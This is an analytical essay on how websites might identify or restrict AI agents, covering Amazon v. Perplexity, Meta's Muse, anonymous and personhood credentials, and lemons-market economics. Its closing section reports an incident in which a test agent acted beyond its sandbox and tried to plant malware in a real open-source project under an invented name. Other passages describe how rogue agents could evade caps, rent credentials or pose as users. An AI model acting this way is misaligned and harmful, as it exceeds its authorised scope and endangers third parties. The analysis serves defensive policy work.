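Supporters must also assume that the organisations issuing identities will stay honest and available. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to say whether identity systems for agents would be effective or practical at scale.

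### If sites refuse identified agents too

These designs do not require a website to admit an agent that identifies itself, and identification can make refusal easier. Amazon could use robots.txt to bar agents that gave a name, but not Muse, which gave none.

Supporters can reply that commercial refusals are a different problem, and that identity would matter more in an outbreak. A shop that wanted agents' business but could not tell them apart would have to accept the rogue ones or refuse them all. If agents were identified, it could keep serving those it recognised. This gives Walmart and QVC, which want to sell through agents, a good reason to admit identified ones, but it gives Amazon little reason to change its policy.

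Lee and Becker want a web where honesty "earns you more access, not less". Besides identification, that would require commercial deals that make agents' visits worthwhile to sites, or a law that requires sites to admit identified agents on reasonable terms. Without one of these, a provider that expects sites to refuse its agent has a reason to keep it looking like an ordinary customer.

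## The case for treating a person's agent as that person

When a customer logs in to a shop's website, the shop knows whose account it is dealing with, whether she clicks through the pages herself or has software do it. Some people think that is all the shop needs to know, because they see an AI agent as a tool, much like a browser. They argue that since the shop doesn't make her register her browser before she buys something, it shouldn't make her register her agent either. The shop should give the agent the same access she would have, hold her responsible for what the agent does, and restrict the agent only if it behaves badly.

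### Perplexity and Meta

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. When Amazon demanded in November 2025 that the assistant stay off its site, Perplexity responded with a blog post called "Bullying is Not Innovation". In it, the company distinguished a user's assistant from crawlers, scrapers and bots, and accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*). A Perplexity spokesperson compared Amazon to a store that lets customers hire a personal shopper only if the shopper works for the store (IBTimes UK, *Amazon Cries Foul Over Perplexity's Shady Tactics in AI Shopping*).

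Perplexity also wrote that "Your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you", a line that Shopifreaks' *Amazon sues Perplexity over its Comet browser* quotes and disagrees with. The comparison with a browser doesn't justify going that far, because browsers normally state their name and version, and an agent could do the same and still be its user's tool. Perplexity presumably wants agents to be indistinguishable from their users because a recognisable agent is easy to refuse.

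Meta built Muse on the same principle, since Muse's visits appear as the user's own activity. The design implies that a shop refusing Muse is refusing the customer who sent it, but Meta has mostly left others to make that argument. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's launch announcement dealt with password safety and that Meta did not answer three news organisations that asked about Amazon's block.

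### The civil-liberties argument

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 US anti-hacking law that carries criminal as well as civil penalties. In April 2026, several organisations that don't sell shopping agents filed briefs supporting Perplexity.

In the *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates over free speech, argue that a service acting at a user's request, using information she is allowed to see, "stands in the user's shoes". Their main concern is journalism and research. If a company could make automated access a crime by sending a cease-and-desist letter, it could stop investigations of itself. They cite a survey of 167 researchers which found that over 100 studies of the social network X had been diverted, stalled or cancelled, often because researchers feared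 a lawsuit.

That survey is about lawsuits and has little bearing on identity checks. But the brief's other examples include researchers who wanted to create test profiles to find out whether housing and job sites discriminate by race or gender. Such a test works only if the site takes the tester for an ordinary visitor. A site that made testers identify themselves could treat them better than everyone else. This is probably the best argument for letting some software pass as its user.

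The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed a brief jointly with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and others. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) warns that a right to forbid tools like Comet would extend to password managers and screen readers, which also change how a person uses a site. On competition, it notes that airlines have used legal threats against fare-comparison services, and it cites an estimate that weakening these services cost consumers $7.3 billion a year.

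Both briefs oppose punishing the people who make such tools. Neither asks the court to make Amazon let them in.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's shop, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent string that would let Amazon recognise it. After technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed, Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar Californian law.

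On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the assistant out while the case continued. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even when it had the customer's. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, she considered the question close. The order never took effect, because stays suspended it during Perplexity's appeal (Ballard Spahr (2026)).

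The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. On 4 August the court chose a different picture, and it did so because of how Comet works:

1. The user's browser, running on her own computer, fetches a page from Amazon.
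2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The assistant carries them out in the browser, which is still the only part that contacts Amazon.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "access" as entering the computer and "whoever" as a person. Because the assistant is "a tool, not a person", and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, they concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's theory could make Perplexity's customers criminals for helping Perplexity trespass. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains. That evidence included the concern that the assistant might not pick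 the best price.

The court kept its decision narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It judged only whether Amazon was likely to win, and it left open claims based on contract or on tort, the law of civil wrongs. Cooley adds that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for a company whose own servers contact the website.

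That last point could matter a great deal to Meta. Muse works from a virtual machine that Meta supplies, so Meta might have the weaker defence even if a customer directed Muse as closely as a Comet user directs Comet. The ruling depends at least as much on which computer contacts the shop as on who directs the agent, so it only weakly supports the general claim that a person's agent is that person.

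Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin, it now relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

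Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss the suit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge dismissed parts of it but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If the assistant reaches Amazon by a different route on those devices, the August reasoning may not apply to them.

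### Websites can still refuse

The August decision concerns whether Perplexity probably broke two anti-hacking laws, and it does not require any website to let an agent in. A shop that has no anti-hacking claim against an agent's maker can still block the agent. Amazon blocked Muse less than seven weeks after the decision.

A footnote in the opinion also leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Breaching such terms can have serious consequences. The data company hiQ persuaded the same appeals court that copying LinkedIn's public profiles was not unauthorised access, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

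Customers may end up worse off in one respect, because if the user is the one accessing Amazon, she may also be the one breaking its terms. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in a comment on McCarthy's article where the decision leaves Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could bring claims against them. I expect Amazon would close accounts long before it sued shoppers, since lawsuits would be bad publicity.

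### When nobody is directing the agent

The Ninth Circuit noted that Comet's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on direction from the user (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). A rogue agent that nobody controls has no user whose access to a website it could share, so the argument that an agent is its user's tool gives the website no reason to serve it.

A rogue AI can pose as a person by logging in with a stolen password or opening an account in an invented name. This disguise works better the more successfully honest agents pass as their users. Perplexity's demand that assistants be indistinguishable from their users would therefore be much more dangerous during an outbreak than it is now.

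The court's reading of the CFAA, that only a person can access a computer, also fits badly when no person directed the agent. A website would then have to look for whoever released it. At the June hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court could decide the case without answering that question because Comet had users.

An agent that exceeds its instructions is a harder case, because it does have a user. Suppose the traveller asks for one cheap ticket and her agent reserves seats on 40 trains to compare them. A railway that treats the agent's actions as hers would cancel the reservations and perhaps suspend her account. This is harsh, but it gives her a reason to choose a careful provider and saves the railway from having to work out why the agent misbehaved. Perplexity's comparison with hired labour fits this case better than the court's comparison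 with a tool, because an employee can disobey.

Users place a huge amount of trust in an agent, as the security blog Educated Guesswork points out, but they may not be able to judge which providers are careful. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports on a proposed class action, filed on 27 November, which alleges that Perplexity's browser kept collecting the addresses of pages people visited after they had switched that collection off. If this unproven allegation is true, part of the software was collecting data for Perplexity against users' instructions, and it would be wrong to attribute that collection to the users.

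### Limits on conduct

Supporters can reply that a website does not need to know who is behind an agent if it puts the same limits on every visitor, whether a person, a person's agent or a thief. It can cap hourly requests and spending, and ask for confirmation before anything irreversible. With these limits, independent developers also don't need to get onto an allowlist.

Rules that apply equally to people and agents work well against some problems. The RealReal, for example, could stop Muse from holding items by limiting how often any account may put the same item back in its basket.

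The main weakness of per-account caps is that they don't limit the total harm an operator can do with many accounts. If each account can do at most *h* of harm, an operator with *k* accounts can do *kh*. Suppose a shop lets a new account spend $200 a day. A rogue agent with stolen card details could take $200 of goods a day through one account, or $200,000 through 1,000 accounts. To keep the total at $20,000, the shop would have to lower the cap to $20, which would frustrate most honest customers. Otherwise it has to make accounts harder to open, which usually means checking identity.

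*AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) notes that operators already get around rate limits by spreading bots across many internet addresses. Agents that copy themselves could readily do the same. In an outbreak, each copy could stay within every limit while the copies together did a lot of damage. A website also sees only its own traffic, so an agent that sends one fraudulent message through each of 10,000 sites might never reach a limit anywhere.

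Caps do little when a single action is enough to cause serious harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran code on its servers, and a limit on ordinary requests is not designed to contain an intruder that can already run code there.

Confirmation steps come closest to testing whether an agent has a user. If the railway asks for approval on a phone that the traveller registered two years ago, a rogue agent with her password cannot complete the purchase unless it also controls the phone or tricks her into approving. The railway learns that she agreed without learning which agent she uses. But a rogue agent that opens a new account chooses the phone number, so the request may go to the agent or to someone it has paid. Confirmation therefore protects existing customers much better than it screens new ones.

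Srinivasan wants users to authorise their agents with a cryptographic signature. She favours x402, a payment protocol built by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, which can link an agent's request to a digital wallet. The signature shows that the sender controls the wallet's key, but not that a person does, since a rogue agent can hold a key too.

She expects websites to add more paywalls and login requirements if they have no way to tell well-meaning agents from harmful ones. Customers with accounts could still send their agents through the login, but people without accounts would lose pages they can now read freely.

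## The case for anonymous credentials and proof of personhood

People don't have accounts on most of the websites they read, so an agent often cannot log in as its user. Supporters of anonymous credentials want such an agent to prove that someone has approved it and that it is staying within a limit, without revealing whose agent it is. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes the aim as systems that "prove behavior without proving identity".

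Mozilla's *PACT*, which describes a design that Mozilla is developing with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others, attributes the harm bots do to scale. A program can post 10,000 spam comments in an afternoon, which a person cannot do. A site that could hold every visitor to a limit could stop this kind of abuse without knowing their names. But the limit has to apply to something scarce, or an attacker will create more identities, which is the weakness of caps on ordinary accounts. Designers of anonymous credentials try to avoid this by tying each credential to something hard to get in bulk, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or a human body.

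Supporters also think that identifying individual agents would itself cause harm. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) warns that a site that can recognise each bot can block the ones it dislikes, including those that act in the public interest. Its examples are bots that monitor law enforcement and bots that carry out the discrimination tests and price comparisons that the ACLU and the EFF defended in the Perplexity case.

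### How Privacy Pass issues tokens

Privacy Pass dates from 2018 and was designed to spare users of Tor, a network that hides people's internet addresses, from solving repeated Cloudflare CAPTCHAs. A visitor solves one CAPTCHA, receives a batch of digital tokens, and submits a token at each later site instead of solving another CAPTCHA.

If the company that issues the tokens could see their serial numbers, it could recognise them later and work out where each visitor had been. Blind signatures prevent this, because the issuer signs a token without seeing it. One version uses the RSA encryption system:

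1. The visitor's software picks a random token number *m* and a random blinding number *r*.
2. It sends the issuer *m* × *r*^*e*, where *e* is part of the issuer's public key. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by another public number, *n*.
3. The issuer checks the visitor, raises the number it received to a secret power *d*, and sends back the result, which equals *m*^*d* × *r*.
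4. The software divides by *r*. This leaves *m*^*d*, the issuer's signature on *m*.
5. A site later raises the signature to the power *e*. If the answer is *m*, the issuer must have signed the token.

With toy values of *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, *m* = 5 and *r* = 2, the issuer receives 7 and returns 28. The software halves 28 to get 14. The site confirms that 14 cubed leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the site has seen 5 and 14. They cannot match these pairs even if they share their records, because other token numbers would have produced the same 7 with a different blinding number. Real systems add safeguards and use numbers hundreds of digits long.

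Cloudflare reports that Privacy Pass handles billions of tokens a day on its network, mainly for services that hide users' IP addresses. Apple has used the same protocol since 2022 for its Private Access Tokens, which certify that a visitor is using approved hardware and software. Mozilla objects that if such checks became the norm, access to the web would depend on buying expensive devices from a few manufacturers.

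Tokens are also awkward for controlling agents. If an agent receives 100 tokens and starts misbehaving after spending two, the issuer has no good way to cancel the other 98. Newer designs replace the batch with a single credential. IETF's *ARC Cryptography* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, describes a credential that can be used a fixed number of times without the site being able to link any two uses. Another design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, puts a hidden counter inside the credential. A site can raise the counter for good behaviour, lower it for bad, and check that it is above some minimum, all without seeing its value. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) had already proposed using anonymous credentials to limit AI agents.

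### Anonymous bot authentication, step by step

Rescorla and Barnes's July 2026 draft applies this cryptography to agents. Suppose a small company runs an agent that compares train fares and wants the agent to read a railway's website without the railway knowing which company sent it.

1. The company registers with an *anchor*, an organisation that vets operators under a published policy. The anchor might require a registered business, a domain name or a payment of $100.
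2. The anchor gives the company an *endorsement*, a signed digital statement that it passed. One endorsement works at any number of websites.
3. On its first visit to the railway, the agent keeps the endorsement to itself and sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows a claim to be true without revealing anything else. The claim is that the agent holds a valid endorsement from this anchor. The railway can check the proof itself or use another company, and the draft calls whoever does the checking the *moderator*.
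4. The proof includes a *nullifier*, a number tied to the railway's domain name and the current time window. The same endorsement always produces the same nullifier at the railway during that window, so the railway would notice if the agent tried to register twice. At a hotel's website the nullifier would be different, so the railway and the hotel cannot use it to find out that they had the same visitor.
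5. The railway issues a *credential* with a usage limit, for example 200 requests a day. All clients of the same anchor must get the same limit, because the railway cannot tell them apart.
6. The agent presents the credential with each request until it reaches the limit. It could send a fresh zero-knowledge proof every time instead, but that would take far more computing power and bandwidth.

The April version of *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) built this on Privacy Pass and the fixed-use credentials described above. The July version uses a newer framework called MoLE. Rescorla and Barnes point out that MoLE's nullifier does not appear to include the website's identity, which might prevent an endorsement from working at more than one site. They also warn that the draft has not yet had significant security analysis.

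The railway gives up some control in exchange for the agent's anonymity. Rescorla and Barnes set out which uses their design supports:

| What a website might want to do | Whether the design allows it |
|---|---|
| Limit the requests that each agent makes | Yes |
| Show agents different pages from people | Yes for agents in general, but not for a particular agent |
| Admit only agents that meet a condition, such as non-profit status or payment | Yes |
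| Tell software from people | Possibly, depending on how anchors operate |
| Accept an approved agent whose internet address changes, or which shares one with others | Yes |
| Keep a list of named agents to admit or refuse | No, except roughly, by using many anchors with different policies |
| Audit what one agent has done | No |
| Confirm that a visitor is one of the site's own services | No |

Rescorla and Barnes deliberately left out the last three because those uses generally require a site to know which agent it is dealing with.

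The protection depends on many operators sharing an anchor. Mozilla suggests that a company could run its own anchor and vouch for its own agents. If Meta did this for Muse, Amazon could block Muse by refusing Meta's anchor, much as it would block a named agent. Amazon would find it harder to single out Muse if Meta used the same anchor as hundreds of other companies, including some whose agents Amazon wanted to admit.

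### One credential per person

An anchor that vets businesses is not much use to someone who runs an agent at home. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. The holder has a separate pseudonym at each service, and nobody can connect these pseudonyms through the credential, even if the services and the issuer work together.

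To enforce the limit, an issuer could check identity documents, scan part of the body, or ask people it already trusts to vouch for newcomers. The new holder then adds a public key to the issuer's list and keeps the matching private key secret. To use the credential on a website, she proves in zero knowledge that her private key matches some key on the list, without showing which. The website uses a nullifier to check whether she has already signed up there. Adler and colleagues expect this to work against even very capable AI because software cannot pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography.

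A person could also let her AI agents use this proof. Adler and colleagues imagine an anonymous marketplace where AI assistants post listings and negotiate prices. The site's operator could verify that a real person is behind an assistant, and could tell when several assistants act for the same person, without learning who that person is.

The railway's site might allow each person three agents and 200 requests a day between them. The traveller could have one agent look for her own ticket and another plan a trip for her parents. The agents have to share the 200 requests because, if each had its own allowance, a person could get more requests by starting more agents.

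World ID is the best-known attempt to build such a system. Tools for Humanity, a company that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and converts each scan into an encrypted code. World, then known as Worldcoin, announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. A rival, Proof of Humanity, had about 17,000 members in 2022, according to Adler and colleagues. World was far larger than other such systems but still reached only a tiny share of internet users. Several governments had investigated it by 2024, and some had restricted its data collection, saying it broke local law, though they later lifted some restrictions. Two lead authors of Adler and colleagues' paper worked at OpenAI, and the paper states that it does not endorse World ID.

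In March 2026 World released a test version of AgentKit, which lets people delegate their World ID to AI agents. The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents* explains that AgentKit extends x402, the payment protocol that Srinivasan favours. A website can request a payment from an agent, proof that a person is behind it, or both. U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents* reports that a website can also recognise when several agents belong to one person and apply a shared limit to them.

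World argues that small payments alone would not stop someone from running a huge number of agents. Its example, quoted in Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*, is the website Moltbook, where it says a few people used large numbers of agents to promote tokens and distort engagement figures. In October, World added tools for banks that include checks on AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). These launches show that a company can build the link between a person and her agents. The Paypers expects adoption to depend partly on how many commercial sites take up x402.

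### Renting 500 credentials

A credential shows that somebody qualified for it, but that person may not be the one using it. Owners can rent out or pool their credentials, and thieves can steal them. If the railway allows each credential 200 requests a day, an operator who rents 500 credentials can make 100,000 requests a day without breaking any limit.

The cap still makes abuse more expensive. If each credential rents for $1 a day, the operator pays $500 a day, or half a cent per request. Someone who earns a tenth of a cent from each page they copy would give up. A tout who needs 20 requests to buy a ticket, and makes $50 reselling it, would pay 10 cents in rent and carry on. If the railway cut the limit to 20 requests a day, the rent would rise to $1 a ticket. The tout would still make $49, but honest travellers comparing several routes would run out of requests. These prices are invented,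 but they suggest that a cap works much better against abuse that needs many low-value requests than against abuse that needs only a few valuable ones.

The operator can also use the same 500 credentials on other websites. Each website sets its own limit and receives a different nullifier, so 100 websites with the railway's limit would together allow 10 million requests a day for the same $500. Mozilla's design could partly fix this by letting many sites use one moderator and share a limit. Mozilla acknowledges that this could concentrate power in a few large moderators.

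A person may also be able to get more than one credential, because Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single one controls access. If the railway accepted credentials from five issuers, one person could make up to 1,000 requests a day, and the operator's 500 lenders could supply up to 500,000.

Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a service doesn't limit how often people can use a credential there. People would verify accounts and hand them over to AI, much as workers now solve CAPTCHAs for bots for a fraction of a cent each. They recommend that credentials expire or that owners periodically prove they still hold them. This should work fairly well against theft, because the thief cannot renew the credential. But someone who willingly lends a credential can still renew it, and honest owners have to renew just as often.

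A rogue agent could not get its own personhood credential, but it could rent one from a person, much as rogue AIs pay for help in Ånestrand's scenario. The expense might still slow an outbreak, since each new copy would have to share a credential or earn enough to rent another.

### Blocking a rogue agent without unmasking its owner

A website can shut out a misbehaving agent without learning whose it is. In Mozilla's design, an agent hands over its credential at each visit and receives an updated one, so the website can block the agent by withholding the new credential. With personhood credentials, the website can suspend the holder's pseudonym. She cannot start again under a new one because her credential always produces the same nullifier for that website, but she can still use other websites.

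The choice between pseudonymous accounts and unlinkable credentials depends partly on how soon the website notices a problem. Suppose the railway discovers on Friday that an agent used a stolen card on Monday. If the agent bought the ticket through an account tied to a pseudonym, the railway can close the account. If the agent presented an unlinkable credential and received an updated one, the railway cannot tell which of Friday's visitors was responsible. Unlinkable credentials therefore seem better suited to reading pages, and pseudonymous accounts to buying things.

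A block may also be temporary. In Rescorla and Barnes's design, the nullifier changes with each time window, so a blocked agent could apparently use its old endorsement to get a new credential when the next window opens. The railway could ask the anchor to withdraw the endorsement, but neither would know which one it was.

The railway could stop trusting the anchor, but that would also punish the anchor's honest clients. In Mozilla's design, the railway might not know which anchor to blame, because the proof shows only that the endorsement came from one of the anchors the railway trusts. Mozilla suggests collecting encrypted statistics that show how much abuse comes through each anchor without identifying any visitor. The moderator also has to give all newcomers the same initial access, because it cannot see which anchor vouched for them, and in practice it would have to set that access to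 suit the weakest anchor.

Blocking an agent from a website does not shut the agent down, and with an anonymous credential, the railway does not know which provider to ask to shut it down. If the agent rented the credential, the block mainly affects the lender, and the agent can rent another. In the earlier model of an outbreak, anonymous credentials might lower *b*, the rate at which rogue agents copy themselves, by making it harder for them to earn money, but they would do little to raise *s*, the fraction of rogue agents that defenders shut down each day.

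Adler and colleagues accept that a personhood credential alone would not let a victim sue an agent's owner, and that some websites will need to know in advance who the owner is. Cloudflare describes the problem as a trilemma, in which an access control system can have only two of three properties: "decentralized, anonymous, accountable". It adds that no widely deployed system makes the same party both anonymous and accountable.

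Supporters can fairly reply that most visits never need tracing, and that when an agent pays by card, the card company usually knows the customer. Hadfield and colleagues would not require names everywhere either, so the two views are largely compatible. Agents could use anonymous credentials for reading and small tasks, and named identities for opening bank accounts or renting computers. The views conflict more over cases in between, such as sending messages to strangers, where one message does little harm but a million could do a lot.

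### When proof becomes compulsory

On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it was working with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify on Mozilla's design. The next day, a critical blog post on ai.rud.is (2026) predicted that people would farm tokens and that the designers would respond by requiring approved hardware. Google had proposed a similar requirement for the web and abandoned it in 2023. The post also listed visitors who have no relationship with any issuer, including Tor users, archives, security researchers and people with unusual browsers.

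The rental example makes this prediction fairly plausible. If credentials are cheap to rent, the obvious response is to require something harder to lend than a subscription, such as a chip inside a phone. Mozilla replies that nobody would be worse off than today, because a visitor without an endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account. But Mozilla also reports that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people, so rogue agents could use the same fallback, and a website under attack would probably remove it.

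Cloudflare concedes that "Infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties". It proposes testing any new system by asking whether anyone in the world could still build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and get access to the web. If approval from particular manufacturers became the only workable proof, Cloudflare thinks the developers should stop.

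Even a voluntary credential could become hard to do without. Adler and colleagues cite economic models in which people with favorable information disclose it, which makes those who disclose nothing look suspicious. An honest person whose agent had no credential would then look suspicious too. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and many of them would be excluded at first if issuers relied on government documents. Issuers could include more of them by using iris scans, but those people would have to trust the issuer with their biometric data.

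### Where the three views disagree

The choice between naming agents, treating them as their users and giving them anonymous credentials depends on six questions:

- **Would honest agents be driven out?** Supporters of named identity expect this if websites cannot tell agents apart, while those who see an agent as its user think limits on conduct could prevent it.
- **Would signing keep rogue agents out?** The value of signed requests, as in Web Bot Auth, depends on how easily rogue agents can get keys that websites trust.
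- **What does it cost to get past each kind of check?** A stolen login, a rented credential and a false company all have a price, and a check deters only those who stand to gain less than that.
- **Who pays?** Named identity favours large providers. Anonymous credentials could help small developers, but only if anchors accept them and websites accept those anchors. Treating agents as their users costs developers least and leaves websites and customers with more of the losses.
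- **What happens when an authority fails?** A registry could leak names, an anchor could approve rogue agents, and either could go offline. Without any such authority, websites would have to rely on their own accounts and defences.
- **Would slower delegation help?** All these checks could make people hand fewer tasks to agents. That might allow more time to make agents safe, or it might mostly hold back the careful users while rogue agents carried on.

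## Whether legitimate agents would be driven out when they cannot be told from rogue ones

The worry that bad agents could push out good ones has a close parallel in the economics of used cars. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) examines what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't, as when a buyer can't tell a bad car (a "lemon") from a good one.

Suppose 100 people want to sell their cars, and half the cars are lemons. Buyers would pay $10,000 for a good car and $5,000 for a lemon. Owners would accept $8,000 for a good car and $4,000 for a lemon, so every car could sell at a price that suits both sides. But a buyer who can't tell the cars apart will offer only the average, $7,500, and no owner of a good car will take it. Once those owners withdraw, buyers realise that only lemons are left and offer $5,000 at most. The 50 good cars go unsold, even though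 each sale would have benefited both buyer and owner.

In Akerlof's own version, the whole market disappears. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and every car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value a car of that quality at only three quarters of *p*, so they refuse to buy at any price. Akerlof counts this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

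A website that can't distinguish legitimate agents from rogue ones is like the buyer, because it can judge only the average visit. But it usually doesn't pay agents or charge them, so there is no price that could fall. Instead, it adds checks, which take honest users time and effort. Akerlof's health insurance example is closer to this situation. When an insurer raises its premium, the healthiest customers leave first, and the ones who stay cost more to insure.

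Judging all agents by their average also weakens the incentive to build safe ones. If a provider with an ordinary safety record supplies 2% of the agents a railway deals with, and it halves the harm its agents do, the average harm falls by only 1%. The provider pays the full cost of the improvement, while its competitors get most of the benefit.

### How many rogue agents a website can tolerate

Let *b* now stand for what a website gains from a legitimate visit, *L* for what it loses from a rogue one, and *r* for the share of agent visits that are rogue. The average agent visit is worth (1 − *r*)*b* − *rL*, which is positive only while *r* is below *b*/(*b* + *L*).

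Suppose the railway gains $2 from each legitimate visit and loses $200 from each rogue one, perhaps because the agent buys a ticket with a stolen card. The railway breaks even when 2/202, or about 1%, of visits are rogue. With 10,000 legitimate visits and 50 rogue ones, it gains $20,000 and loses $10,000, for a net gain of $10,000. If the number of rogue visits doubled, the net gain would fall to zero and the railway would have no reason to admit agents.

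The share of rogue visits at which a site should refuse all agents depends heavily on what an agent can do there. If a rogue visit to a timetable page costs a cent in server time and a legitimate one is worth a cent, the page can stay open to agents until half of their visits are rogue. A bank that gains $2 from a legitimate visit and could lose $20,000 from a rogue one should refuse agents once about 1 in 10,000 visits is rogue. The same outbreak could therefore lead banks to refuse agents while most public pages stay open to them. Nobody appears to have measured the rogue share at an ordinary website, so it is hard to say how close any site is to its threshold.

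The railway might respond to its losses by adding a check. The result depends on whom the check turns away:

| | Legitimate visits | Rogue visits | Rogue share | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | $10,000 |
| Check that drives off 60% of legitimate agents and no rogue ones | 4,000 | 50 | 1.2% | −$2,000 |
| Check that drives off 20% of legitimate agents and stops 80% of rogue ones | 8,000 | 10 | 0.1% | $14,000 |

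With the first check, the railway loses money on agents and stops accepting them, even though no more rogue agents are coming than before. In this version of Akerlof's unravelling, the check drives away enough legitimate agents to push the rogue share over the threshold.

An entry fee can do similar damage. If the railway charged $1 a visit, half the legitimate agents might leave, while thieves who expected to make $200 would pay. The railway would then be only $5,050 ahead, about half what it made without the fee.

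### What makes a check worth having

Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics with Akerlof, studied how people can prove a quality that others can't see. In his best-known model, employers can't observe ability, but able workers find it easier to get a degree. Employers can then identify able workers by their degrees, even if the degrees taught them nothing, because for other workers a degree takes more effort than the better job is worth. If everyone found a degree equally easy to get, it wouldn't help employers tell workers apart.

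A check on agents likewise helps only if it is harder for rogue agents than for legitimate ones. If it drives off the same share of both, the railway does no better than it would by admitting everyone or refusing everyone. Even a check that is harder for rogue agents may not be worth it. In the example, legitimate visits bring in twice as much as rogue visits cost, so the share of rogue agents the check stops has to be more than double the share of legitimate agents it drives off. A check that stops 50% of the rogue agents and drives off 30% of the legitimate ones would leave the railway $1,000 worse off than having no check.

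Account age is one test that is harder for rogue agents to pass. If the railway admits agents only on accounts at least two years old, a long-standing customer's agent already qualifies, while a rogue agent has to wait or steal an account. But an honest new customer also has to wait.

Suppose that 7,000 of the legitimate visits and only 5 of the rogue ones come through old accounts, while the other 3,000 legitimate visits and 45 rogue ones come through new accounts. The railway gains $13,000 from the old accounts and loses $3,000 on the new ones. It does best to refuse agents on new accounts, even though this turns away 3,000 legitimate visits. A website that can see some of a visitor's history is therefore more likely to drive out new legitimate agents than to drive out all legitimate agents.

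### The open-source maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found in July 2026 that an agent could fabricate some of the evidence people use to judge strangers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that were trying to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network and took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to change.

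The project was myNetwork, a network-scanning program on the code-sharing site GitHub that had nothing to do with the test. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the agent had linked the program's developer to the simulated network through the domain of an email address. The agent used the name miraholt31 to submit a bug fix containing hidden code that would download malware.

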